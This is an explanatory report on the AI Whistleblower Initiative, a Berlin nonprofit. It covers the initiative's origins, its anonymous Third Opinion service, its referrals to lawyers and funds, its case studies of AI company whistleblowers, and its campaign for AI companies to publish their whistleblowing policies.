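# The AI Whistleblower Initiative (formerly OAISIS) and its support for AI company insiders

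## What is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and how did it come about?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small nonprofit project in Berlin that supports insiders (current and former employees and contractors) at the companies building the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insiders can ask AIWI for an outside expert's view of something that worries them at work. It connects those who want to go further with lawyers and support organisations. It also presses the companies to publish their internal whistleblowing rules, and argues for stronger legal protection in the United States and the European Union. Until July 2025 it was called OAISIS.

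### Whistleblowing and its three channels

Whistleblowing means raising a concern about misconduct or danger at one's organisation with someone able to act on it. A leak to the press, like Edward Snowden's, is one way of doing this, but not the usual one. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, distinguished three channels in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2025. Internal reports go to someone within the company, such as a manager or the board. External reports go to a regulator or another authority. Public disclosures go to journalists or directly to the public, and people turn to them when a regulator has made no progress, or when they expect a regulator to make matters worse or collude with the company.

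Koch's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought of the channels as rungs of a ladder, with more personal risk at each step. Koch agreed that most insiders see it that way, but he distinguished what people believe from what the law allows. Figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about breaches of securities law, are consistent with this view. About 75% of the people who received an award in the 2021 fiscal year had first raised their concern internally, according to a passage quoted in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The figure applies only loosely to AI companies because it covers people whose tips succeeded in a field with an established regulator. It also leaves out everyone who reported internally and then gave up.

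The same newsletter summarises an argument that helps explain why insiders matter so much in AI, made by Jason Green-Lowe, Fynn Fehrenbach and Mark Reddish of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. They argue that companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, and that this gap persists for several reasons. Developers update models so fast that an outside analysis is out of date when it appears. The models' inner workings are hard to interpret, so it is hard to predict what they will do, even with access. Governments lack qualified AI experts, and officials and engineers do not communicate easily or trust each other much. An employee who watches a test go wrong, or sees a manager skip it, may know about the problem months before a regulator could.

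In its profile on a recruitment site, the AI Whistleblower Initiative calls insiders "the first (and possibly only) signals for catastrophic developments". It is easy to believe that insiders would be the first signals but harder to believe they would be the only ones, since outside evaluators also test models, although they mostly depend on the access that a company grants them. Labenz guessed that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of people worldwide are in a position to spot a critical problem over the next few years, and that a few dozen of them will ever seriously consider sounding the alarm.

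### The OpenAI affairs of 2023 and 2024

Labenz had been in that position himself. He took part in the red-teaming of GPT-4, in which testers try to provoke failures in a model before its release. He came to think that the exercise was too small and too weak, and that OpenAI's early safety measures were ineffective. No organisation like AIWI existed for him to consult, and he asked friends in the AI safety community for advice before taking his concerns to OpenAI's board. OpenAI dismissed him from the programme.

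Few people outside knew of such cases at the time. A run of public events at the same company, OpenAI, made the subject urgent for Koch. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. Koch recalls this as the first time he and his collaborators doubted that all was well even in organisations that professed the best intentions. They sped up their research.

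The following spring, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had taken concerns about the company's security to the board. Labenz says OpenAI fired him for breaking the chain of command. Koch, more cautiously, mentions both the sharing of information and the escalation to the board. OpenAI's stated reason was an alleged leak. Neither Koch nor Labenz was a party to the case, and the reason remains disputed. But an OpenAI employee following it in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that even using the internal channel, the first step in raising a concern, might get them fired.

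In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep their vested equity, as Rocket Drew recounts in The Information. Vested equity is the stake in the company that an employee has already earned, and at a fast-growing AI company it can be worth more than years of salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was among those who brought the practice to light, and *New AIWI Resource*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's announcement of a collection of insiders' stories, credits one person's refusal to sign with exposing it. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the requirement. OpenAI also published its whistleblowing policy, which sets out who may report what to whom. A year later, no other leading AI company had done so, according to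 a press release by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025).

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories included Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher. The letter called on AI companies to make four commitments: to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover criticism of risks; to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation; to support a culture of open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. The second commitment depended on there being such an organisation for insiders to approach in confidence. Koch had by then been planning something similar for several months, though he had started from a rather different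 problem.

### From a problem of trust between rivals to a service for individuals

Koch was a volunteer researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2016, where he worked on differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He then became a management consultant in Hong Kong and started a software business, which another company acquired in 2023, according to *Karl Koch*, his biography on the AI Whistleblower Initiative's website. He had expected advanced AI to take much longer, but ChatGPT changed his mind, and he began asking governance researchers what would be most worth building. Transparency came up repeatedly. Ways to increase it included tracking the computing hardware used for AI, which others took on, and whistleblowing.

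His first argument for it, in mid-2023, came from game theory. Suppose two developers would both prefer to go slowly and test carefully, but each fears losing ground if the other cheats. They can still cooperate if the contest has many rounds, because each can answer a broken promise by breaking its own in the next round. This works only if each can find out whether the other has kept its word. Public statements about speed and safety are not enough, since a cheating company would make the same statements. If employees can safely report a broken promise, the promise is more believable, and so cooperation is more likely.

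One weakness of the argument is that a company that means to cheat can also choose who knows about it. A report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, which AIWI's newsletter summarised in July 2025, rated whistleblower programmes as a potential path to reliable verification. It had a major reservation, however: a state could hide violations from its staff, secure their loyalty or intimidate them. Companies have fewer means of intimidation than states, but the exit agreements at OpenAI show that they have some. Koch's project went on to address this obstacle by focusing on the position of individual insiders, and gave less attention to the larger scheme of trust between rivals.

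Koch began the research phase in earnest in early 2024. Accounts differ on how many conversations it involved. In December 2024 the founders spoke of over 50 people. The podcast's notes give over 100, and when Labenz described these as a hundred insiders, Koch corrected him, saying it was 170 governance researchers and some insiders. Conversations after the launch may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Koch also says he talked to well over 100 people during 2024 alone. No account gives the number of insiders, which would be the most useful figure for a project that builds on knowing what insiders need.

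Koch's co-founder is Maximilian Nebl, a programmer who had led engineering and quality assurance at financial technology companies and been a chief technology officer in logistics. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Maximilian Nebl*, he is in charge of security and all the technology, which matters because a carelessly kept server log could expose a source. On 12 December 2024 the two launched Third Opinion, a free service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential information. One of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers had helped develop it. In the launch press release, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), Saunders endorsed it as a way for lab employees to judge whether their organisations "are acting in the public interest as they claim".

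The published founding dates roughly fit this sequence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *About AIWI* gives early 2024, when the research began. Drew's January 2026 article in The Information puts the project's start "a year ago", which is roughly when the public first heard of it. Early 2024 is the better date for the organisation's founding, and December 2024 for the launch of its first service.

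### The change of name

On 25 July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative announced on Bluesky that "OAISIS is now AIWI". It said its work and values would stay the same, and the only reason it gave for the change was that the new name strengthened its commitment to whistleblowers and insiders. It is unclear whether OAISIS stood for anything. The launch press release, the renaming announcement and the annual reports of the project's host all use the old name without spelling it out. It may just be the word "oasis" with the letters AI worked into it.

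The founders may have changed the name because the old one was hard to decode, which would have been a handicap in a public campaign, but they have not given this as their reason. Their December 2024 press release referred to "AI professionals" and did not use the word "whistleblower". On 30 July 2025, five days after the name change, they launched a public campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill in Washington. Both founders' biographies on the website still list their "Role at Oaisis".

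### Host, people and money

AIWI is hosted by Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., though it calls itself independent. Whistleblower-Netzwerk is a German registered association that has advised and campaigned for whistleblowers since 2006 and had about 100 members in 2024. Its annual report, *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, describes OAISIS as a project that the association set up with experts from the start-up scene, on their initiative. The association keeps the project's bank accounts, and its managing director, Kosmas Zittel, is listed as a partner on AIWI's team page.

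The Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)* wrongly lists Psst.org, another organisation that supports whistleblowers, as AIWI's parent. AIWI's own page names only Whistleblower-Netzwerk, and the host's report for 2025 describes Psst.org as a partner with which the project published a paper. AIWI also refers people to Psst.org, which may explain the mistake.

The team page lists ten people, including Zittel and the two founders. Three are volunteers, one is a legal fellow and one is a consultant. The payroll is smaller than the team list. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the project's host, reports in its *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025* (annual report for 2025) that fundraising had allowed the project to add two paid staff.

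The accounts attached to that report show that AIWI received €224,405 from the National Philanthropic Trust and €40,781 in other donations in 2025, and spent €159,981. About €62,500 of the spending went on staff, excluding wage tax and social security contributions. About €105,500 remained at the end of the year, enough for roughly eight months at the same rate of spending. The host recorded no income or spending for the project in 2024, and the project's bank account held €1.94 on 31 December of that year. The money for the year of research and the launch of Third Opinion did not pass through these accounts, so they don't show who paid for them.

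In 2025, AIWI brought in about 72% of the income of its host association, Whistleblower-Netzwerk. Funding for the association's environmental project ran out the same year. If AIWI's main grant ended, the association's finances would suffer too.

The identity of the donor behind that grant is not public. The accounts label it as coming from a donor-advised fund, in which a donor gives money to a charity and recommends where it should go. The grant is made in the charity's name, so the donor can remain anonymous. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), from the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), identifies the charity as National Philanthropic Trust UK and confirms that the money was for AIWI alone. It also shows that the host received no public grant above €10,000 in 2025. AIWI names no funders on its team page, and its *Support Us* page says only that it relies entirely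 on donations.

The only candidate is a recommendation of $251,000 for OAISIS, payable through Whistleblower-Netzwerk, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, as the funder. Converted into euros, the sum is close to the trust's grant. But the fund warns that some of its recommendations may never become grants, and no document connects this one to the trust's grant, so the match is a guess.

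Labenz was among the evaluators in that funding round. He has also personally made modest donations to AIWI, helped it raise money and volunteered for it, all of which he disclosed at the start of his interview with Koch. That interview, between AIWI's founder and one of its supporters, is the fullest account of how the project began.

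## What help can a worried AI company employee get from it?

AIWI built its services around the reasons insiders gave for staying silent. Much of its evidence comes from a survey that was still open in the summer of 2025, when Koch described the early results on The Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge how serious a risk was. None was confident that government would understand a report and act on it. Over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers. About 55% worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it. Most had received no training in how to raise a concern, and all wanted companies to publish their policies.

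Experience did not seem to make risks easier to assess. One senior member of a safety team rated their own difficulty in assessing them as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. Koch guessed that junior staff are given well-defined problems to work on, while senior staff have to decide which problems matter. He added that the pattern might only reflect a small sample.

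The exact size of this small sample is unknown. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network and later added a public call for responses, but Koch did not say how many people had answered. He also gave no number in November 2025, when he and Abra Ganz of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment used one of the results in an opinion piece on Californian law. If Koch rounded the percentages correctly, at least eleven people answered. Eleven is the smallest group that can produce 55% (six out of eleven), and ten out of eleven is just over 90%, so all of his figures could come from eleven people. Even if AIWI had picked eleven insiders at random and all had given the same answer, the true share of insiders who would give that answer could plausibly be as low as three in four.

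AIWI did not choose the respondents at random, and its recruitment probably biased the answers in different directions. People a whistleblowing group can reach through its network are more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such organisations, so the 90% may be too low for the workforce as a whole. They are also more likely to favour publishing the policies, so their unanimous support is weaker evidence of what the whole workforce thinks.

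*SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, reports that every respondent was at best "Not Very Confident" that government would both understand their concerns and act on them. Because the question combines understanding and action, someone who expects officials to understand a warning but do nothing would give the same answer as someone who doubts they would understand it. The answers also predate the whistleblowing channel that the EU's AI Office opened in late 2025.

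AIWI does not appear to have published a full report on this survey. The five most recent items in its *Publications*, which run from November 2025 to July 2026, are legal analyses, commentaries and a set of case studies. AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The university's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report on it but has published no results so far.

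AIWI has to verify that anonymous respondents to its second survey work where they say they do. It plans to use controlled recruitment links, trivial questions that only an employee could answer, and checks for contradictory responses. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises prospective respondents "no metadata collection". The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a cautious insider would want to know which kind AIWI collects.

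### How Third Opinion works

AIWI's Third Opinion service addresses the first of these barriers, the difficulty of knowing whether a worry is justified. *Third Opinion*, the guide to the service, gives four conditions for using it. The question should concern the development or deployment of frontier AI models and stem from a worry that the company is acting, or may come to act, against the public interest. The matter should not be public yet, and the insider should be uneasy about approaching experts directly. Anyone unsure whether they qualify can still submit a question. The worries can range in scale from a tester's warning that nobody followed up to a company automating its own AI research without telling the public.

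The insider writes a question that contains nothing confidential and submits it through Tor, which passes an encrypted connection through a series of relays so that the site cannot see where the visitor is and the visitor's internet provider cannot see which site they have reached. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, which the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *GlobaLeaks* describes as free and open-source software for setting up a secure reporting platform. AIWI runs its own copy on an encrypted server in Germany. AIWI also advises people to use a private computer and an unfamiliar public network, and to have an AI model on their own machine rewrite the question to disguise their writing style.

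The site then issues login details. It stores no email address and can't send notifications, so the insider has to log in every day or two to check for a reply. AIWI usually arranges a call over anonymous software, with the camera off and no real names, to improve the question and discuss who should answer it.

AIWI recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel. The insider can suggest names, ask who the experts are, or refuse to let anyone unnamed see the question. Experts must have no meaningful tie to the insider's company and must accept confidentiality terms before they read anything. They may let the question inform their own research, but may not reveal that it reached them through Third Opinion. AIWI passes their answers to the insider, relays any follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

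AIWI illustrates all this with a fictional employee, Tom, who notices that his company, Omega AI Labs, does not publish its model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves). Unsure whether he is overreacting, he asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" and checks back two days later.

On the call, Tom and the AIWI team replace his question with several better ones. They ask what should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should and shouldn't publish them, and what leading labs have done in the past. Tom suggests two researchers whose work he knows, and AIWI adds a third. The researchers reply over about three weeks, and Tom uses their answers to persuade his team to change its policy.

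An outsider could only have answered Tom's original question in general terms, because the right answer depends on facts about Omega that he can't disclose. In the reworded questions, he asks for criteria that he can apply himself to what he knows, without the experts learning which company they are discussing.

That example is an easy one, though, because anyone can see whether a lab publishes its evaluations and compare it with other labs, and a three-week wait for an answer would do no serious harm. An insider who has seen a model behave in a way nobody has publicly described would have a harder time. AIWI asks for questions that are as specific as possible, but also tells insiders to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading them and trying to guess the source. If only two or three companies could have run into the problem, few questions will be both specific and hard to trace.

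### What it cannot do

An expert who sees only the reworded question may give sound advice that doesn't fit the insider's actual problem, because the insider may have left out the most important detail, perhaps without realising that it mattered. AIWI helps with the wording and relays follow-up questions, which should catch some of these mistakes, but it does not guarantee that it will find experts or that they will be right. The ban on confidential information makes this problem worse, but AIWI keeps it so that people can ask for help before they have disclosed anything. It refers those who need to discuss the details to a lawyer.

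AIWI also cannot promise that what it receives will stay secret. At the launch, the founders acknowledged that a court could force them to hand over any conversation they had not yet deleted. To limit what they hold, they ask insiders to leave out names and confidential material, and they delete everything after 21 days without activity, or sooner if the insider asks. This is a reasonable precaution, but someone who typed too much into the form would be exposed until the deletion. AIWI also says that it cannot guarantee anonymity, since much of the risk comes from the insider's own devices and habits.

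The short retention period also has a drawback. Tom's answers took about three weeks to arrive, which is as long as AIWI keeps an inactive conversation. An insider who stopped checking might come back to find the conversation gone.

### Lawyers, money and security

If the answers do not settle the matter, AIWI refers the insider to organisations whose lawyers can hear the whole story under attorney–client privilege. The Tech Worker Handbook explains that a lawyer may not disclose what a client has discussed with them unless the client agrees, provided that the client could reasonably expect the conversation to be private. Conversations with AIWI do not have this protection. In its directory of support organisations, the *Contact Hub*, AIWI offers to help people choose among them but tells them to leave out any details of their concern, because a court could later obtain the conversation.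 Elsewhere on its website, AIWI calls its own consultations "confidential", but this is a promise of discretion, which a worried employee could easily mistake for the legal protection that only a lawyer can offer.

The directory lists seven organisations besides AIWI, and most charge nothing. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, takes a small share of any SEC reward. The Government Accountability Project has defended more than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years and works for free or at reduced rates. Psst runs an encrypted "Safe" for people who are unsure how serious their information is. They can speak to a lawyer immediately or, as AIWI's *Psst* describes, deposit what they know and wait. If someone else deposits a matching concern, Psst contacts them so that they don't have to come forward alone.

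Few of these organisations have their own AI specialists, and some insiders told AIWI they doubted a lawyer would understand the problem. AIWI therefore offers to introduce the experts from the Third Opinion stage to the insider's lawyers, where the law permits. The Signals Network, which finds free lawyers for 70% of its clients, has agreed to work this way, according to AIWI. This also makes up for the main weakness of Third Opinion, because an expert whom a lawyer brings in under privilege can examine the facts that the insider had to leave out of the anonymous question.

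AIWI urges people to see a lawyer before they raise a concern, even internally. Koch gave the example of a Google employee who reported research misconduct and lost their job. A friend happened to know a lawyer with some background in whistleblowing law, and the employee had happened to use a word in their internal emails ("fraud", as Koch recalled) that later helped them claim legal protection. Without that luck, the case might have gone differently. Koch said that even people who had already blown the whistle at AI companies often had not thought of themselves as whistleblowers. They had a concern, their manager did not share it, and they went one level up.

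AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts the usual legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, and Koch recalled a figure of about $400,000 for Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. AIWI could not pay such bills itself, because a single case at the top of the usual range would cost more than all the money it had left at the end of 2025.

The initiative directs people to three funds, each of which decides for itself whom to support. LASST, which specialises in AI safety cases, pays only legal expenses, and only for matters in the United States. Psst and The Signals Network also work abroad and can help with living expenses, therapy, physical security or a change of career. Help with physical security or a change of career may matter most to someone whose industry has only a handful of large employers.

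AIWI's advice on digital security starts with a threat model, a list of what a person has to protect, who might want it, how they might get it and what would stop them. AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* then covers practical steps such as encrypting devices and removing hidden data in files that can reveal who made them, when and where. AIWI also helps people obtain secure hardware. Koch said it had already given some at-risk insiders "hardened" devices, meaning computers or phones set up to resist intrusion.

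These measures, including Tor, protect a message on its way out of the company, but they can't stop the company from narrowing down who knew the information in it. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents. They gave it news articles based on leaks, and it looked for matching internal text and for the employees who could have seen it.

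### What happened to people who spoke up

The ChatGPT story appears in *Case Studies*, a collection that AIWI published in March 2026 with Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers. The collection is meant to show insiders what speaking up has involved for others. It covers six whistleblowers who gave their names and sixteen anonymous disclosures, selected from more than 70 cases. AIWI worked from public sources and asked the named whistleblowers for comments, but did not contact the companies.

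Four of the six named whistleblowers began by raising their concerns internally. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google about a censored search engine it was building for China, then resigned and campaigned against the project, which Google abandoned. Timnit Gebru's manager had approved her research on the risks of large language models, but Google executives blocked its publication and forced her out. Shane Jones warned Microsoft that its image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, and later took the matter to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. His reports to American regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles.

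AIWI lists only outside channels for the remaining two cases, Haugen's at Facebook and that of Kokotajlo and the other Right to Warn letter signatories. But its newsletter says that internal channels came first in all six cases.

All six cases led to some change at the company, according to AIWI, but other insiders can't count on the same result. These cases are well known partly because something came of them, and a warning that a manager quietly suppressed would be unlikely to reach AIWI's list. AIWI is also inconsistent about how much some of the cases achieved. It says that Kokotajlo's case "significantly influenced" SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, but in announcing the collection, it calls the direct link unknown.

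The personal outcomes vary widely. Three of the six later founded organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth at the time, by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he has not found another job. At least three of the six had legal support.

The anonymous disclosures all date from March 2025 to February 2026, and most reached the public through journalists. One of the strongest disclosures was about a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In another disclosure, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations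 of its main models from months to days.

Other entries fit the description less well. The source for a story about xAI's Pentagon contract was a former Pentagon official, and federal employees were among the sources for a story about the government's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The entry on OpenAI's subpoenas against its critics relies partly on named sources. AIWI also miscounts the cases by company, attributing six of the sixteen to OpenAI and five to xAI, while the list in its *Anonymous Sources* contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

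AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than going public by name. That may well be true, but its collection is weak evidence because it compares a year of press stories with six named cases that AIWI chose itself. Some of the effects the collection lists are also doubtful. For example, French police raided xAI's offices a few days after the Washington Post described the company's weak safeguards, but they may have planned the raid before the article appeared.

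### Reception and use

Third Opinion's founders said it was meant only to help people judge whether a concern was well founded, and was not quite a whistleblowing service. Using it did not commit anyone to a disclosure. When it launched, Zvi Mowshowitz listed it among ways to get involved in his newsletter *AI #95*, describing it as a "free consultation service for potential lab whistleblowers".

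Any such service faces the question of whether insiders can trust it with secrets. Earlier that year, *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, a similar offer that Stein-Perlman posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed confidential calls with staff at AI companies and introductions to lawyers for potential whistleblowers. One commenter asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret, since people would be "risking a lot" by talking to him. Stein-Perlman replied that he had no real way to demonstrate it, though another commenter vouched for him.

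People can use Third Opinion without giving their name, their employer or any confidential facts, so they don't have to trust it as much. They can also read the published security tests of its software. But they still have to trust AIWI to run the server as it says it does and to choose experts who will keep quiet.

The warmest public endorsement came from Labenz, who hosted Koch's interview and is also a donor and volunteer. He said he would have used the service while he was testing GPT-4. OpenAI said it removed him because he had discussed the matter with outsiders, and he thought an anonymous consultation might have kept him on good terms with the company. He may be right, but he also conceded that OpenAI might have removed him anyway for going over his managers' heads.

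AIWI has published no figures on how many people have used Third Opinion, how long they waited, or how many went on to see a lawyer, so an insider can't tell whether the service is experienced or untried. Low numbers would not prove failure, because few people are ever in a position to need this kind of help, and Labenz pointed out that nobody would call if companies handled concerns well. A yearly total of questions received and answered would be unlikely to expose anyone unless it were very small, and AIWI asks AI companies to publish much the same statistics about their own reporting systems.

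## Has its campaign changed what AI companies publish about whistleblowing?

The campaign has had some effect. When AIWI launched Publish Your Policies on 30 July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had made its whistleblowing policy public. Anthropic has since published part of its own, and OpenAI has replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one that addresses several of AIWI's criticisms. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not published theirs by June 2026, and none of the six publishes regular figures on how its whistleblowing system works in practice.

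### What the campaign asks for

The launch announcement, AIWI's *AI Companies*, lists 33 supporters. Fourteen come from the whistleblowing field, including Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group. The other nineteen work on AI or its governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

On the campaign's web page, also called *AI Companies*, AIWI sorts disclosure into three levels. At Level 0, outsiders can judge almost nothing, because the company says only that it has a policy, makes a general promise not to retaliate, and gives an email address or hotline.

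Level 1 means publishing the policy itself. It should set out whom the company protects, what they can report and to whom, how long an investigation takes, how to appeal the result and how to go to the authorities instead. AIWI also wants a clear statement that the policy gives people rights they can enforce individually.

Level 2 means publishing evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation, and the percentage of people who made reports and later left the company. AIWI also suggests anonymous surveys of whether staff know about the system and trust it.

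AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1. In its first ratings, all six companies reached Level 0, but only OpenAI reached Level 1 and none reached Level 2. The ratings cover only transparency, so a company could get the highest rating even if the figures it published showed widespread retaliation. AIWI was also lenient about Level 1. It later criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for not promising feedback to people who report concerns and for leaving it unclear whether anyone could enforce its protections. Feedback and enforceability are both on the Level 1 list, though AIWI describes the items as examples. A company seems to reach Level 1 by publishing its policy, whatever the policy contains.

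### The case for publishing

AIWI argues that internal channels have to work because most whistleblowers try their own organisation first. This matters more in AI than in most industries because many of the feared risks involve no illegal conduct. AIWI explains in its LessWrong post *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that the law may not protect an employee who reports that a company has broken its own safety rules. A whistleblowing policy can provide that protection, but only if it gives the employee the right to sue the company for retaliation.

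Employees can already read their own company's policy, but publication would let them do so without anyone at work noticing. One insider said in AIWI's survey that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the whistleblowing procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the procedures. Publication would also let lawyers and researchers look for gaps and job applicants compare employers.

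AIWI's evidence that companies benefit too is less direct. It cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a reason to want employees to use internal channels, but it doesn't show that they will use them more once the policy is public.

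The precedents are more persuasive. The chip-equipment maker ASML, Heineken and the bank ABN Amro all publish their whistleblowing policies. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. Those statistics fall well short of everything in Level 2, but they show that large companies can release such figures without obvious harm.

A published whistleblowing policy is unlikely to reveal trade secrets, because it describes procedures and guarantees. AI companies have raised that concern in a different dispute, over legislation. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that these could expose trade secrets, which might happen if an employee handed documents to a regulator. AIWI goes too far in saying that transparency "costs nothing", since someone has to check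 a document before its release and critics may misread it, but these drawbacks are small.

A more serious objection is that a published policy can be weak, or that managers can ignore it. AIWI concedes both points, calling publication necessary but not sufficient. A reassuring policy could even do harm by drawing people into an unsafe channel. The National Whistleblower Center, one of the campaign's supporters, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports. AIWI cites research in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under federal law involved people who had reported internally. That share is high partly because most whistleblowers start inside the company, but the finding explains why AIWI tells people to see a lawyer first. It is also the best argument for Level 2, since only outcomes can show whether a channel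 is safe.

### Why companies keep their policies private

The fullest record of the companies' reasons comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its AI Safety Index grades AI companies about twice a year, partly on their answers to a questionnaire. AIWI contributed to the whistleblowing research for the summer 2025 edition, which the institute released on 17 July 2025, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). In that edition, published thirteen days before AIWI's campaign began, the institute called on all AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

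The questionnaire asks companies with a private policy to explain why they keep it private. In summer 2025 xAI answered, "Only applies to xAI employees", in the form that the Future of Life Institute published. That is true of most staff policies and doesn't explain why xAI keeps its policy private. In the next round xAI left the explanation blank. Anthropic gave no reason either, but told the institute that it expected to share more soon. Google replied that it had a public policy and pointed to its code of conduct, but also mentioned several internal policies that cover whistleblowing. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) did not accept the code as a substitute.

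Meta answered in 2026 that its policy was available to all staff and summarised in its code of conduct, but it did not justify keeping the full policy private. In these answers, no company identified any harm that publication would cause.

xAI's answers also show how little outsiders can learn from a questionnaire. In summer 2025 the company said that management had to approve an investigation before it began, that nobody could report anonymously and that it protected only current employees. A few months later it said that investigators could act on their own and that anonymous reports were allowed. Over the same period its list of reportable concerns shrank from four kinds, including safety concerns that break no specific policy, to breaches of the law alone. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. Nobody outside the company can tell.

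OpenAI's answers can be checked against its policy, and one of them overstates the protection it offers. The company told the institute that the policy fully protects people who disclose concerns to outside parties, which the question defined to include journalists. In the policy itself, OpenAI (2026) protects reports to public authorities everywhere. It mentions protection for disclosures to the media only in an appendix for the European Union, where they may be protected in limited circumstances. Elsewhere it lists media leaks as misconduct that colleagues should report.

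One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch described the letter in Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* but would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. He said that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch, had expected such a reaction and was comfortable with its legal position. He regretted spending time on "roadblocks rather than on collaboration". Other companies were supportive, according to The Information. It is unclear without the letter whether the company objected to the demand for publication or to something narrower, such as the way AIWI had approached its employees.

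### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards that increasingly capable models require. The whistleblowing policy does not cover lawbreaking or other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under separate internal policies.

Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the company's promise to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, which no other frontier AI company had publicly promised. If Anthropic also published the results, AIWI said, it would be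 the first AI company to reach Level 2. Anthropic had once shared some information about use of its reporting system in a review with METR, which evaluates AI models, but had not committed to doing so regularly.

AIWI also wanted to know how the policy fits with Anthropic's unpublished policies, how far it covers research partners and other non-employees, and on what legal basis the company calls an internal report a "protected activity". The last question matters most to an employee, because a company can call a report protected without giving the person who made it anything to rely on in court.

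In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its public policy on reporting breaches of its scaling rules, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It told the Future of Life Institute that its broader whistleblowing policy remained internal, so employees who suspect fraud still have no public document to consult.

### OpenAI's new policy

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's first whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, with outside specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who was convenor for the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems. It then discussed 13 recommendations with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI released its revised policy on 12 January 2026. AIWI counted eight of the 13 recommendations as wholly or partly met, including three of the five it considered critical (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns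 Policy*, 2026).

The three critical improvements were these:

- **Who handles reports.** The compliance team now coordinates them. AIWI had objected to the large role of the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company. It considers this objection partly met, because it is still unclear how independent compliance is.
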